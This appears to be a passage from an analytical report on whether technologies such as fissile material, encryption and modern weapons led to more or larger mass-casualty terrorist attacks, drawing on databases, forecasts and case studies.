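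The world has plenty of fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that there were about 1,240 metric tons of highly enriched uranium and 570 tons of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Countries without nuclear weapons own about 47 tons of the plutonium, and nearly all of that belongs to Japan. In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2018), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison described Japan's stock as enough for 1,300 weapons.

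Fissile material is therefore scarce for terrorists only because governments guard and track it, and they don't always do either well. International inspectors monitor very little of the highly enriched uranium in countries with nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has also lost track of declared material in Iran. IAEA (2026) warns that the longer its inspectors cannot check those stocks, the greater the risk that they cannot rule out a diversion.

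### What smugglers have been caught with

The IAEA keeps a database of nuclear and other radioactive material that has gone missing or turned up where it should not be. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 through 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most had nothing to do with weapons. About 14 percent involved nuclear material of any kind, including uranium that is useless for a bomb. The rest involved other radioactive material, such as medical and industrial sources, or contaminated objects such as scrap metal.

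According to the IAEA's breakdown by motive, reported in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, only 359 incidents were confirmed or likely cases of trafficking or malicious use. These include frauds in which the seller had no radioactive material. The motive in another 1,120 is unknown, and 3,147 were unrelated to trafficking or malicious use. Reports rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025 because countries reported old incidents late.

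An IAEA (2019) fact sheet separates out the weapon-usable material for the years up to 2018.

| Incidents, 1993–2018 | All materials | Highly enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 285 | 12 | 2 |
| Motive unknown | 965 | 3 | 1 |
| Unrelated to trafficking or malicious use | 2,247 | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 3,497 | 33 | 4 |

The last two columns leave out smoke detectors and instruments that contain a little plutonium. The remaining 37 incidents are about 1 percent of the total, and half of them were unrelated to trafficking, as when enriched uranium turned up in scrap metal. Most seizures of weapon-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, the last in 1994. IAEA analysts found that most confirmed cases of nuclear trafficking from 1993 to 2005 involved low-grade material such as reactor fuel pellets, and that the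 sellers mainly wanted money.

These numbers come from voluntary reports by governments and largely reflect what the authorities found, so nobody knows how many sales succeeded. Some of the gram quantities seem to have been samples from larger stocks that the sellers said they had or could get. Still, a group that secretly bought enough for a bomb in the 1990s has had about 30 years to use it, and no such attack has happened.

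### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan spread nuclear technology further than any published article did. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch company helping to develop centrifuges for a European enrichment consortium. He took the designs home and used them to build Pakistan's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and a group of engineers and traders in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They bought or made parts wherever was convenient. Allison cites their workshops in Malaysia as a sign that advanced manufacturing had made such components easier to produce.

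Khan's network gave its customers far more than published knowledge, selling them drawings, parts, advice and the names of suppliers. Libya even received documents for a nuclear weapon. But it still failed to make any highly enriched uranium, despite its oil money and years of secret purchases. It had ordered enough parts for about 10,000 centrifuges but got only a few small groups of machines working. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, which gave up the programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

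All known customers of A. Q. Khan's network were states, probably because a buyer of centrifuge parts still needs a factory, a steady supply of uranium, trained staff and a government that allows the work. Iran and North Korea had these, and both eventually enriched uranium on a large scale. There is no good evidence that Khan sold bomb-grade uranium or a finished weapon, either of which would have been far more useful to a terrorist group.

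In August 2001, Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan, and US officials later said that they had discussed nuclear weapons. The meeting shows that al-Qaeda was interested in getting help, but it did not give the group a way to obtain fissile material.

North Korea later became a supplier itself, helping Syria build a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Israel bombed the reactor in 2007. Allison feared that North Korea might one day sell nuclear material to terrorists too. Matthew Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, thought that states were extremely unlikely to do this on purpose except in a few circumstances.

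### Three forecasts

In a 2004 book, Allison judged it more likely than not that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb somewhere within ten years. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and lost. In 2018 he put the chance of an attack before the end of 2024 at 51 percent or higher, but none occurred.

Allison compared his first miss to one toss of a slightly weighted coin, and said that only a lifetime without an attack could show statistically that his estimate was wrong. Two periods without an attack make his estimate less credible, but they don't disprove it, because there was a 24 percent chance of that outcome even if both forecasts were right. Suppose someone in 2004 thought Allison's 51 percent and a rival figure of 5 percent were equally likely to be correct. After the two periods, that person should give Allison's figure only about a one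 in five chance of being correct.

His second forecast also implied a higher annual risk than his first. A 51 percent chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year, but only seven years remained when he made the second forecast, so the same 51 percent implied nearly 10 percent a year.

Bunn, also at Harvard, tried to make the assumptions behind such estimates explicit. His model starts with the number of capable groups that want a nuclear weapon and how often each tries to get one. It then multiplies the chances of getting the material, turning it into a working bomb, and delivering it. In his example, two such groups each have a 30 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year, or an average of 0.6 attempts a year between them. They have four ways of getting a weapon or the material for one.

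| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supplied by a state | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Any route | 100% | | 20% |

Each attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting the material, then a 40 percent chance of making a working bomb from it, then a 70 percent chance of delivering and exploding the bomb. Any one attempt therefore has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in an attack. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack is about 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years. By coincidence, experts whom Senator Richard Lugar surveyed in 2005 also gave an average of 29 percent, but for a nuclear attack of any kind in the next decade. Most of them thought terrorists were more likely than a government to launch one, according to a Johns Hopkins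 APL (2024) review. None thought their own country was spending too much on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Bunn presented his numbers as one plausible set and warned that the uncertainties were very large. Some of the numbers look high even on the evidence he had. He knew of only three to six attempts to acquire material in the previous 15 years. If there were no others, each group tried in 10 to 20 percent of years rather than his 30 percent, and the ten-year risk falls to between 11 and 21 percent.

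Bunn's model gives an even chance of no attack over 20 years, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against it. But the model also predicts about 12 attempts in that time to get a weapon or the material for one, with only a 7 percent chance that all of them would fail. No terrorist group is confirmed to have obtained either. Unless one did so secretly, Bunn's original numbers were probably too high or the risk fell after he published them.

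In his book *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller listed about 20 things that a terrorist group would have to do to carry out a nuclear attack, such as finding a corrupt insider, moving the nuclear material across borders without being caught, recruiting skilled people and keeping them all quiet. If a group has an even chance at each of 20 steps, its chance of completing all of them is about one in a million.

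Mueller's general view has held up better than Allison's. He thought al-Qaeda's nuclear efforts were feeble and that governments were overestimating them, and nothing that has come out since suggests that the group was close to a bomb. His list of 20 steps explains well why the task is hard, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk. The one-in-a-million figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that a group has an even chance at each step. With a 90 percent chance at each step, it would succeed about 12 percent of the time. The steps are also related, because a group organized enough to bribe an insider and smuggle out the material is probably better than most at recruiting engineers, and it can try again after some kinds of failure. An analyst can also lower the estimate just by splitting one step into two.

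Other sceptics were less extreme than Mueller. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2007) favoured a probability about a tenth of the high estimates at the time, because nuclear material was so hard to get, but still called the risk very dangerous. That position fits the record at least as well as Mueller's.

### Did the warnings help to prevent an attack?

In an article for Harvard's Belfer Center, Allison explained that his first forecast applied only if governments stayed "on autopilot", doing no more and no less than they were already doing. They did a good deal more, so the lack of an attack by 2014 does not show that the warning was baseless.

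When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 22,000 of its smaller nuclear weapons were spread across 14 of the 15 new countries. Dick Cheney, then US defense secretary, said in December 1991 that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. The United States paid to help return the weapons to Russia and secure them, and by Allison's account, no loose weapon had turned up 25 years later.

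Governments also reduced the number of places where a thief could find weapon-usable material. Allison counts 52 countries with such material in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 in 2016, the year of the last of four international summits on nuclear security. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) puts the number at 22. More than 50 civilian research reactors closed or switched to fuel unsuitable for weapons. Around 2000, the makers of a common medical isotope were using 40 to 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. They now use none, according to NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks. Ukraine had given up its last weapon-usable material by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in the east.

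Small improvements at several stages can add up. If both the chance of getting the material and the chance of making it work fall by half in Bunn's model, the ten-year risk drops from 29 to 8 percent. Bunn also calculates that a counterterrorism campaign that removes a fifth of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40 percent would lower the risk to 9.4 percent. But he starts from the annual risk instead of the risk per attempt, and the correct figure is about 15 percent, roughly half the original.

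Better security is probably only part of the explanation. Bunn was puzzled that terrorists had never clearly attacked a nuclear site to steal material, although some research reactors had little more than a night watchman and a chain-link fence. If many groups had badly wanted the material, at least one would probably have tried before security improved. The last seizure of a kilogram or more of nuclear material, in 1994, also came long before the nuclear security summits. Few groups seem to have had both the ambition and the ability, and the war on al-Qaeda after 2001 left even fewer.

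The programmes are no defence of Allison's second forecast either, because he had already listed most of these improvements when he put the chance of an attack above one half. Several of the dangers he named later got worse. The nuclear deal with Iran broke down, and cooperation between the United States and Russia on nuclear security did not recover. Efforts to dispose of surplus plutonium have also stalled since the forecast period ended. The IPFM panel reports that the United States stopped a disposal programme in May 2025 and that Russia formally left a joint agreement that October. Islamic State's loss of territory reduced the danger, but a 51 percent chance was still very probably too high.

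### Radioactive material is easier to get

Hospitals, builders and factories use radioactive sources for jobs such as treating cancer and inspecting welds. Someone could scatter this material with ordinary explosives, making a dirty bomb, but it cannot produce a nuclear explosion. The IAEA has recorded 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993. More than half happened during transport, and in most of those cases the material is still missing. The most dangerous sources are usually recovered, because the authorities look harder for them.

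No one is known to have set off a dirty bomb in an attack so far, though Allison wrote in 2018 that a terrorist dirty bomb was inevitable. By Binder's figures, 9.6 percent of the events in START's CBRN database, or about 57, involved radiological material. No more than about ten of these got as far as an attempted attack. Another 3 percent of events involved attempts to acquire nuclear material.

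One reason for the lack of interest is that the death toll would probably be low. Scattering a radioactive source dilutes it, so in most scenarios the explosion would kill more people than the radiation. The worst known accident with a stolen source happened in 1987, when scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic and broke it open. People passed the glowing powder around for days. About 250 were contaminated and four died. Some attackers might be drawn to the terror and the long, expensive clean-up that followed, but a group that wants to kill many people can do so more easily with guns or ordinary bombs.

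## Did strong encryption for everyone lead to more deadly attacks?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in effect a long secret number, can read it. It is strong when even a government with the fastest computers could not find the key by trying every possibility. Governments can lock up uranium, but encryption is a mathematical method that anyone with a computer can use once someone has published it.

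Encryption could add to deaths only indirectly, by hiding plots that the police would otherwise have discovered and so raising the share of attempts that succeed. But it also protects people whom attackers might target. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning wrote in *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway* (1994) that it guards against espionage, sabotage and fraud. Banks, hospitals and dissidents rely on it. Unlike the spread of dynamite, which did nothing to protect people from bombs, wider use of encryption makes spying and theft harder.

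### From secret codes to a default setting

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work on codes in secret, and two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a key beforehand. In 1976 the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which removed the need to do this. In its usual form, each user has a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to that user, but only the private key can decrypt it, so people who have never met can write to each other in secret.

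In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a home computer do this. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the rules did not cover printed books. Denning and Baugh (1997), in *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, described how dozens of volunteers scanned the code for a new version of PGP from a printed copy, and it then appeared on a server in Norway. The government moved most of these export controls to the Commerce Department in 1996 and relaxed them greatly in 2000.

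The government had also tried to promote encryption that it could unlock. The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) developed and the White House announced in 1993, encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of each key for investigators with legal authority. Denning defended the plan in a 1994 mailing-list post, *D.Denning Reply*. She thought the government's standard might become so common that criminals who avoided it would struggle to communicate with anyone else. That year Matt Blaze of Bell Labs showed that users could keep the encryption and disable the government's access. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the plan failed.

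For the next two decades most people found encrypted email too much trouble. Then companies built end-to-end encryption into ordinary messaging apps, so that only the sender's and recipient's devices could read a message and the company could not. WhatsApp finished doing this in April 2016. France's parliamentary intelligence committee, the Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), cites estimates that 97 percent of messages from mobile phones now go through messaging apps, and that 60 to 80 percent of those are end-to-end encrypted. Denning and Baugh correctly predicted in 1997 that many criminals would use whatever encryption came with popular products.

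### What officials predicted

In the late 1990s, FBI director Louis Freeh told a Senate committee that widespread strong encryption without a way in for the police "will devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism", according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. In July 1997 he told another committee that unless the police had a way to obtain keys, their ability to solve serious crimes and stop terrorist attacks would be "severely impaired". *Banning Encryption to Stop Terrorists* (Brantly, 2017), which argues against weakening encryption, quotes this testimony.

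Officials returned to the subject in the 2010s, warning that investigators were "going dark". Sally Yates, then US deputy attorney general, said that even with legal authority to search, "we can't get the information that we need", as Pereira quotes her. But officials had few figures. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, admitted in 2015 that "we've done a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). In 2018 the FBI conceded that it had overstated how many phones it could not open in a year. It had told Congress and the public that there were nearly 7,800, but the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

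Officials predicted that they would be able to read fewer messages and that more criminals and terrorists would succeed as a result. The loss of readable messages is much easier to measure than its effect on crime.

### Denning and Baugh's survey

In February 1997 Denning and William Baugh, a former FBI official, began sending computer-crime investigators a questionnaire about cases in which they had encountered encryption. They did not try to reach every police agency, and they left out classified intelligence work.

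They heard of only a few investigations that encryption had derailed, including two thefts of intellectual property and one case of counterfeiting. Freeh had also reported that encryption frustrated five intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996. The most troubling case involved an 11-year-old boy who had killed himself after sexual abuse. Police thought his electronic organizer might contain information about the abuser, but they had been unable to decrypt it for more than a year and a half.

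In most cases, investigators still managed to read the encrypted files. Suspects gave them the key, or they found it on a disk, guessed the password or exploited a flaw in the system. They read files belonging to Aum Shinrikyo and to Ramzi Yousef, who had organized the 1993 truck bombing of the World Trade Center, though they had enough other evidence to convict Yousef. But breaking the encryption sometimes took months or years, which may not matter much in a trial but would make the messages useless for stopping an attack.

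The FBI's computer specialists found encryption in 5 to 6 percent of about 2,000 cases in 1996. Denning and Baugh thought the number of such cases was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year. At those rates, if the total number of cases stayed the same, nearly every computer search would have involved encryption within four to eight years. Encryption spread much more slowly in wiretaps.

### What the wiretap counts show

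Each year, US courts publish the number of wiretaps in which police encountered encryption. Boing Boing (2013) relayed a report that encryption had thwarted court-approved wiretaps "for the first time". Freeh's figures from the 1990s suggest it had happened before, but the courts did not collect such data then.

| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Wiretaps that encountered encryption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
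| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 22% |
| 2024 | about 2,280 | 608 | 27% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30% |

The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) concluded prematurely from the 2015 figures that officials had exaggerated the problem. The number of state wiretaps in which police encountered encryption had fallen from 22 to seven in a year, even though state courts had authorized more wiretaps. But in 2025, police encountered encryption in 525 of 1,735 wiretaps, or 30 percent, and could not decrypt the messages in 486 of those 525, or 93 percent, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. The true share of wiretaps affected is probably higher than 30 percent, because prosecutors sent no data for 329 of the 1,735. Excluding those, it is 37 percent.

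Even these figures leave out cases in which the police never applied for a wiretap. The average wiretap cost nearly $93,000 in 2025, and an investigator who knows that a suspect uses only WhatsApp has little reason to ask for one. Wiretaps have fallen 58 percent since 2015, as one would expect if many investigators had given up on them. But at least the latest drop has other causes. The Drug Enforcement Administration went from 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025, mainly because it had finished clearing a backlog.

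A wiretap that encounters encryption can still be useful, since the suspect may also make unencrypted calls. Arrests from wiretaps rose by 3 percent in 2025 while the number of wiretaps fell by 24 percent. We can learn very little about mass-casualty attacks from these counts, because drug cases made up 83 percent of the applications in 2025, and homicide and assault about 6 percent. The courts also don't count foreign intelligence surveillance, which the government often uses against suspected terrorists.

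### How jihadist groups used it

The best evidence that reading messages can save many lives comes from before encrypted apps were common. Graham (2016), in *How Terrorists Use Encryption*, writes that US intercepts helped stop al-Qaeda's 2006 plot to bomb transatlantic airliners, a 2007 plot against US soldiers in Germany and a 2009 plot to bomb New York. The airliner plot alone could have killed more than a thousand people. News reports of these successes pushed al-Qaeda towards encryption. In 2007 it released its own encryption program, which made PGP's existing code easier to use.

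Plotters still made mistakes when they had better encryption. Rajib Karim, a British Airways worker in Newcastle, exchanged encrypted messages with an al-Qaeda cleric in Yemen about attacking aircraft. As far as anyone knows, Western agencies could not read the messages as he sent them. But after his arrest, British police deciphered them over several months because he had saved what they needed on his computer. Reda Hame, whom Islamic State trained in Syria and sent back to France in 2015, forgot his passwords and the names of the websites he was supposed to use. *#Tech4Terror vs. #Tech4Good*, an article in the Fletcher Forum, argues that most extremists will fail to use encryption properly even after training, just as most office workers fail to follow basic security rules.

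Sid Ahmed Ghlam did use encryption properly. According to *The Islamic State's External Operations and the French-Belgian Nexus* (Brisard and Jackson, 2016), he sent his handlers many encrypted messages about a planned attack on a crowded church near Paris in April 2015, and they arranged weapons for him. He killed one woman, accidentally shot himself in the leg and called an ambulance.

In May 2015, two gunmen attacked an exhibition of Muhammad cartoons in Garland, Texas. That morning, one of them had exchanged 109 encrypted messages with an Islamic State operative, which the FBI could not read. A police officer shot the gunmen before they killed anyone. Officials often cited Garland as a warning about encryption. It was a fair example of intelligence lost to encryption, but nobody knows whether the messages would have led police to the attackers in time.

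Much of Islamic State's communication on Telegram was not secret. GWU Program on Extremism's *Encrypted Extremism* (2019) examined 636 channels and groups in which supporters posted English-language material between June 2017 and October 2018. Because supporters wanted an audience, researchers could study these channels and groups, and Telegram could close them. Telegram offers end-to-end encryption only in private chats, and users must choose to turn it on. So when officials say that a cell used Telegram, the company may have been able to read the messages.

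### Paris and Brussels

After gunmen and bombers killed 130 people in Paris on 13 November 2015, several officials blamed encryption. The French interior minister, Bernard Cazeneuve, said that the people behind every attack in France that year had used encrypted phones or computers, but the evidence that the November attackers did so is weaker than his statement suggests.

According to a French police report described in The Irish Times' *Paris attacks*, investigators found many disposable phones but no emails or online chats from the attackers, and concluded that the group must have used encryption. That is plausible, but people who share a safe house can also plan face to face, and the attackers coordinated during the attack with ordinary calls on new phones. Graham reports that police found a phone outside the Bataclan concert hall on which someone had downloaded Telegram seven hours before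 the attack, but the police recovered no messages. In December 2015, officials said that some attackers had used WhatsApp and Telegram before the attack, though officials might never learn what they had written (The Washington Times, 2015).

French intelligence missed the attackers for other reasons too. Patrick Calvar, head of the domestic intelligence service, explained some of them in a closed hearing in May 2016 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Patrick Calvar*, 2016). The authorities placed Samy Amimour, one of the Bataclan gunmen, under formal investigation in 2012. French law then barred the intelligence services from monitoring him, and he left for Syria in 2013. In the summer of 2015, Calvar's service warned about Abdelhamid Abaaoud, who led the attackers, but could not find him as he travelled through Europe. A lawmaker on the inquiry said that two intelligence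 chiefs had admitted to a "global intelligence failure", according to Firstpost's *Paris terror attacks*.

The case against encryption is stronger for the Brussels attacks. Najim Laachraoui, who made the bombs for the Paris attacks, hid in Brussels for four months while police and intelligence services across Europe searched for him. Rotella reports in *The Dark Side of Privacy* that Laachraoui used Telegram and other apps to discuss new targets and bomb-making with a commander in Syria. In March 2016 the cell lost its rifle ammunition in a police raid, and the commander told Laachraoui to attack with bombs alone. A week after the raid, he and two other bombers killed 32 people at the airport and on the metro.

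Anyone who had read those messages would have known that an attack was coming, but they would first have had to find the right accounts. Investigators learned what the messages said only afterwards, from a laptop the cell left behind. Calvar said that nobody was intercepting the Brussels cell's communications, and that he was not sure his service could have decrypted them anyway. Encryption probably helped keep the cell hidden, because intelligence agencies could no longer search large volumes of readable traffic for a wanted man's messages.

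Cronin argues in *Terrorist Innovation in the Digital Age* that digital technology lets small groups recruit, strike at a distance and run complex systems, all of which once required a national army. A commander in Syria directing bombers in Brussels fits her description well, except that Islamic State was not a small group. It held territory, had plenty of money and sent an estimated 60 to 180 operatives to Europe.

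### Other ways to read a message

Critics of giving police access to encrypted messages point out that police can still learn a lot without it. Companies can often still hand over metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. Police can also search a phone they have seized or hack one remotely, because messages have to be readable on the device. In April 2016 Italian police heard an Islamic State commander's WhatsApp message urging a man near Milan to blow himself up, because the man played it aloud in a car where police had hidden a microphone.

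Police have also broken into whole networks. EncroChat sold encrypted phones popular with drug traffickers. In 2020 French police, working with the Dutch, put malware on the handsets and read users' messages for more than two months. By 2023 Europol, the EU's police agency, had attributed 6,558 arrests to the operation. In 2021 Belgian, Dutch and French police did much the same to Sky ECC, a similar service with about 170,000 users.

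These operations show that police can defeat strong encryption without a law that weakens it for everyone. Britain's National Crime Agency said reading EncroChat messages had helped it deal with more than 200 threats to life, mostly in disputes between criminals. But police could justify hacking every EncroChat phone because they believed nearly all the users were criminals, and they could not claim that about WhatsApp's users.

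Hacking individual phones is slow and expensive. France's parliamentary intelligence committee found that requests to do it rose from about 2,400 in 2020 to 5,700 in 2024. But there were still 14,300 requests for ordinary phone taps, which now produce much less information than they used to. The committee also says metadata often can't prove that a distant organizer ordered a crime. This weakens the critics' case, because Islamic State directed its deadliest plots in Europe from abroad.

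Child sexual abuse is probably the strongest part of the police case against end-to-end encryption. Companies find much of the known abuse material by scanning messages, and they can't do this on their servers if only users' devices can read the messages. Reports to the main American clearing house fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024. Some of the fall came from a change in how companies group reports, but Meta also began making end-to-end encryption the default on Messenger in December 2023. This harm is serious, but it isn't evidence about whether encryption led to more mass-casualty attacks.

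### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British users. US officials said in August that Britain had dropped the demand, but by October newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users.

American officials had meanwhile become more favourable to encryption. In December 2024, US cybersecurity officials advised people to use encrypted messaging after Chinese hackers broke into US phone companies and reached systems they used for court-ordered wiretaps. Critics had long warned that outsiders would exploit any special access built for the police, and the hack was a good example.

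In France, the Senate added a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would bar the government from forcing companies to weaken their encryption. The parliamentary intelligence committee opposed the clause in May 2026, arguing that its wording, which covers any "non-consensual" access to protected data, could also undermine ordinary phone taps. The committee wants companies to give investigators access to particular suspects' messages without lowering security for everyone else, and considers this technically conceivable. An expert group set up by the European Commission is working on a plan for this.

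Nobody has yet shown that this is possible on a large scale. Even if it were, determined plotters could switch to another app. With a simple search, Brantly found more than 180 messaging apps, 31 of which had code that anyone could copy and change. Denning's 1994 argument still partly holds, because many criminals use whatever is already on their phones. Access to the most popular apps would therefore probably help catch careless plotters more often than those trained by a group like Islamic State.

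### What can be said about deaths

If every death in Paris and Brussels were due to encryption, the total would be 162, slightly fewer than Timothy McVeigh killed with one truck bomb. The number due to encryption is probably much lower, because the attackers had rifles, explosives, safe houses and experienced leaders, and the police had missed several chances to stop them. Brantly finds no significant evidence that weaker encryption would have prevented any of the attacks in the United States. Many of those attackers acted alone or in pairs and had no contacts abroad with whom to discuss their plans.

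Deaths from jihadist attacks in the European Union fell just after WhatsApp encrypted everyone's messages. Europol counted 135 in 2016, 62 in 2017 and 13 in 2018. Islamic State was also losing its territory in those years, so the fall doesn't prove that encryption made no difference, but it does make a large effect unlikely.

A smaller effect would be hard to detect and could still matter. Suppose police normally stop 80 of every 100 plots, and encryption hides five of those 80 from them. They still stop 75 percent of plots, but attacks rise from 20 to 25, a 25 percent increase. Nobody has good enough figures on foiled plots to rule this out, and nobody knows how many people encryption has saved from stalkers, criminals or violent governments.

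Encryption is a closer parallel to AI than a weapon is because it is a general-purpose tool. Most people use it for ordinary purposes, it helps defenders as well as attackers, and an attacker still needs a weapon. Its record suggests that such a tool can make police work much harder without a visible rise in deaths. But encryption can only hide a conversation, so Laachraoui still needed someone in Syria who could answer his questions about explosives. An AI system that could answer those questions would replace the expert as well as the means of contact.

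## Have mass-casualty attacks become more frequent or larger overall?

Terrorist attacks became much more frequent between 1970 and 2014 and less frequent after that. The Global Terrorism Database lists about 650 attacks for 1970, about 5,000 for 1992 and nearly 17,000 for 2014. Better record-keeping explains some of the rise, but probably not most of it. Deaths also peaked in 2014, at more than 45,000, according to START's *Global Terrorism in 2017* (2018). START (2020) counted nearly 8,500 attacks and more than 20,300 deaths for 2019, the fifth consecutive year of decline. The death totals include attackers, who accounted for about three in ten deaths in 2017.

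Figures for the latest years come from a different database, which counts far fewer deaths. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) puts the peak at 10,882 deaths in 2015 and the total for 2025 at 5,582, the lowest in its records, which begin in 2007. The two sources give different totals, but both show deaths falling by about half from the peak. Deaths fell while encrypted messaging apps, small drones and online weapons manuals were becoming easier to get.

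Wars account for most of the rise and fall in deaths. The Institute for Economics & Peace counts nearly 159,000 deaths from 2007 to 2025, 98 percent of them in countries with an armed conflict. Since 2007, deaths in Iraq have fallen by 99 percent, while the share of the world's deaths in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, has risen from less than 1 percent to more than half. In 2025, about 70 percent of deaths occurred in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

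Western countries had 990 deaths over the whole period, or about one in 160 of all deaths. If access to technology drove the total, their share should be much larger, because people there can buy almost any civilian product. But insurgents in the Sahel depend on cheap automatic rifles and explosives, and their wars might be smaller without these weapons.

### Attacks that kill at least 100 people

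The largest attacks followed a similar trend. Johnston's *Selected terrorist attacks and related incidents worldwide*, a private compilation last updated in April 2024, lists the date and death toll of each one he has found.

| Period | Attacks with at least 100 deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 4 | 0.4 |
| 1980s | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1990s | 17 | 1.7 |
| 2000s | 40 | 4.0 |
| 2010s | 53 | 5.3 |
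| 2020 to March 2024 | 12 | 2.8 |

Half of the 40 attacks in the 2000s took place in Iraq, and 30 of the 53 in the 2010s took place in Iraq, Nigeria or Syria.

Johnston warns that his lists are incomplete. This one omits the massacre near Tikrit in June 2014, when Islamic State fighters shot probably more than 1,000 captured Iraqi recruits. He also counts dead attackers, so a 2019 attack in Cameroon qualifies with 101 deaths, 64 of them Boko Haram fighters. START excluded attackers and still found 176 occasions between 1970 and 2014 when terrorists killed more than 100 people in one country on one day, according to HSToday. That is almost twice as many as Johnston lists for those years. START's count also peaks much more sharply, with 26 such days in 2014 after an average of about four a year.

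Both counts show a large increase up to the mid-2010s, and the number has since dropped. The Institute for Economics & Peace found five attacks with more than 100 deaths in 2024 and only one in 2025, when militants killed over 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso.

Attacks on this scale are a tiny fraction of the total. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) sorted 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019 by death toll. About half killed nobody, fewer than 4 percent killed more than ten people, and 149, or about one in 1,100, killed more than 100. Yet one or two attacks can account for a large share of a year's deaths. Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 caused 13 percent of all terrorism deaths that year. In 2025, the New Orleans and Bondi Beach attacks caused 29 of the 57 terrorism deaths in Western countries.

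### Mostly bombs and guns

Attackers changed their weapons little across the same 168,003 attacks. In *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021), explosives account for 48.78 percent of the attacks and firearms for 26.77 percent. Together they caused 67.1 percent of the 339,435 deaths. The other attacks include those with arson, knives, vehicles, and, very rarely, chemical or biological weapons, as well as cases in which nobody identified the weapon.

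Bombs and guns also dominate the 149 largest attacks. Bombing was the main method in 46 of them and armed assault in 43. Another 23 were hostage-takings, and 27 combined several methods.

The 20 deadliest attacks of 2025 all took place in Africa, and organized armed groups carried them out, mostly with guns. In three of them, all in eastern Congo, Islamic State fighters killed between 43 and 70 people with machetes or other blades. They could kill that many with blades because they had enough men and the villagers or worshippers they attacked could not defend themselves.

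*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that guns and bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the past decade. It attributes this to terrorist groups being cautious about new technology. A new kind of bomb that fails wastes scarce money and may lead the police to the group, so most groups wait until a technology is common and others have shown that it works.

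### The power law

In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used the RAND-MIPT database to test whether the largest attacks fit the same statistical pattern as smaller ones. They found that death tolls follow a power law, meaning that larger attacks become rarer at a steady rate, without a sharp cut-off. Human heights do have a sharp cut-off, so nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. If heights followed a power law with the same average, they calculate, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

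For attacks that kill at least ten people, the rule is:

**share that kill at least x people = (x ÷ 10)^−(α − 1)**

The exponent α determines how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises. With α at 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. A lower α means a heavier tail, in which very large attacks make up a greater share of the total.

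Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, used this approach to judge whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and found an exponent of about 2.4 for those with at least ten deaths. They removed the New York attack so it could not influence the result, and fitted curves to 10,000 random resamplings of the remaining data. From these they calculated the chance that at least one attack in those 40 years would kill 2,749 people or more, the toll their database gives for New York.

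The estimated probability was between 11 and 35 percent, depending on the curve. An attack of that size was therefore unlikely in any given decade but not very surprising over 40 years.

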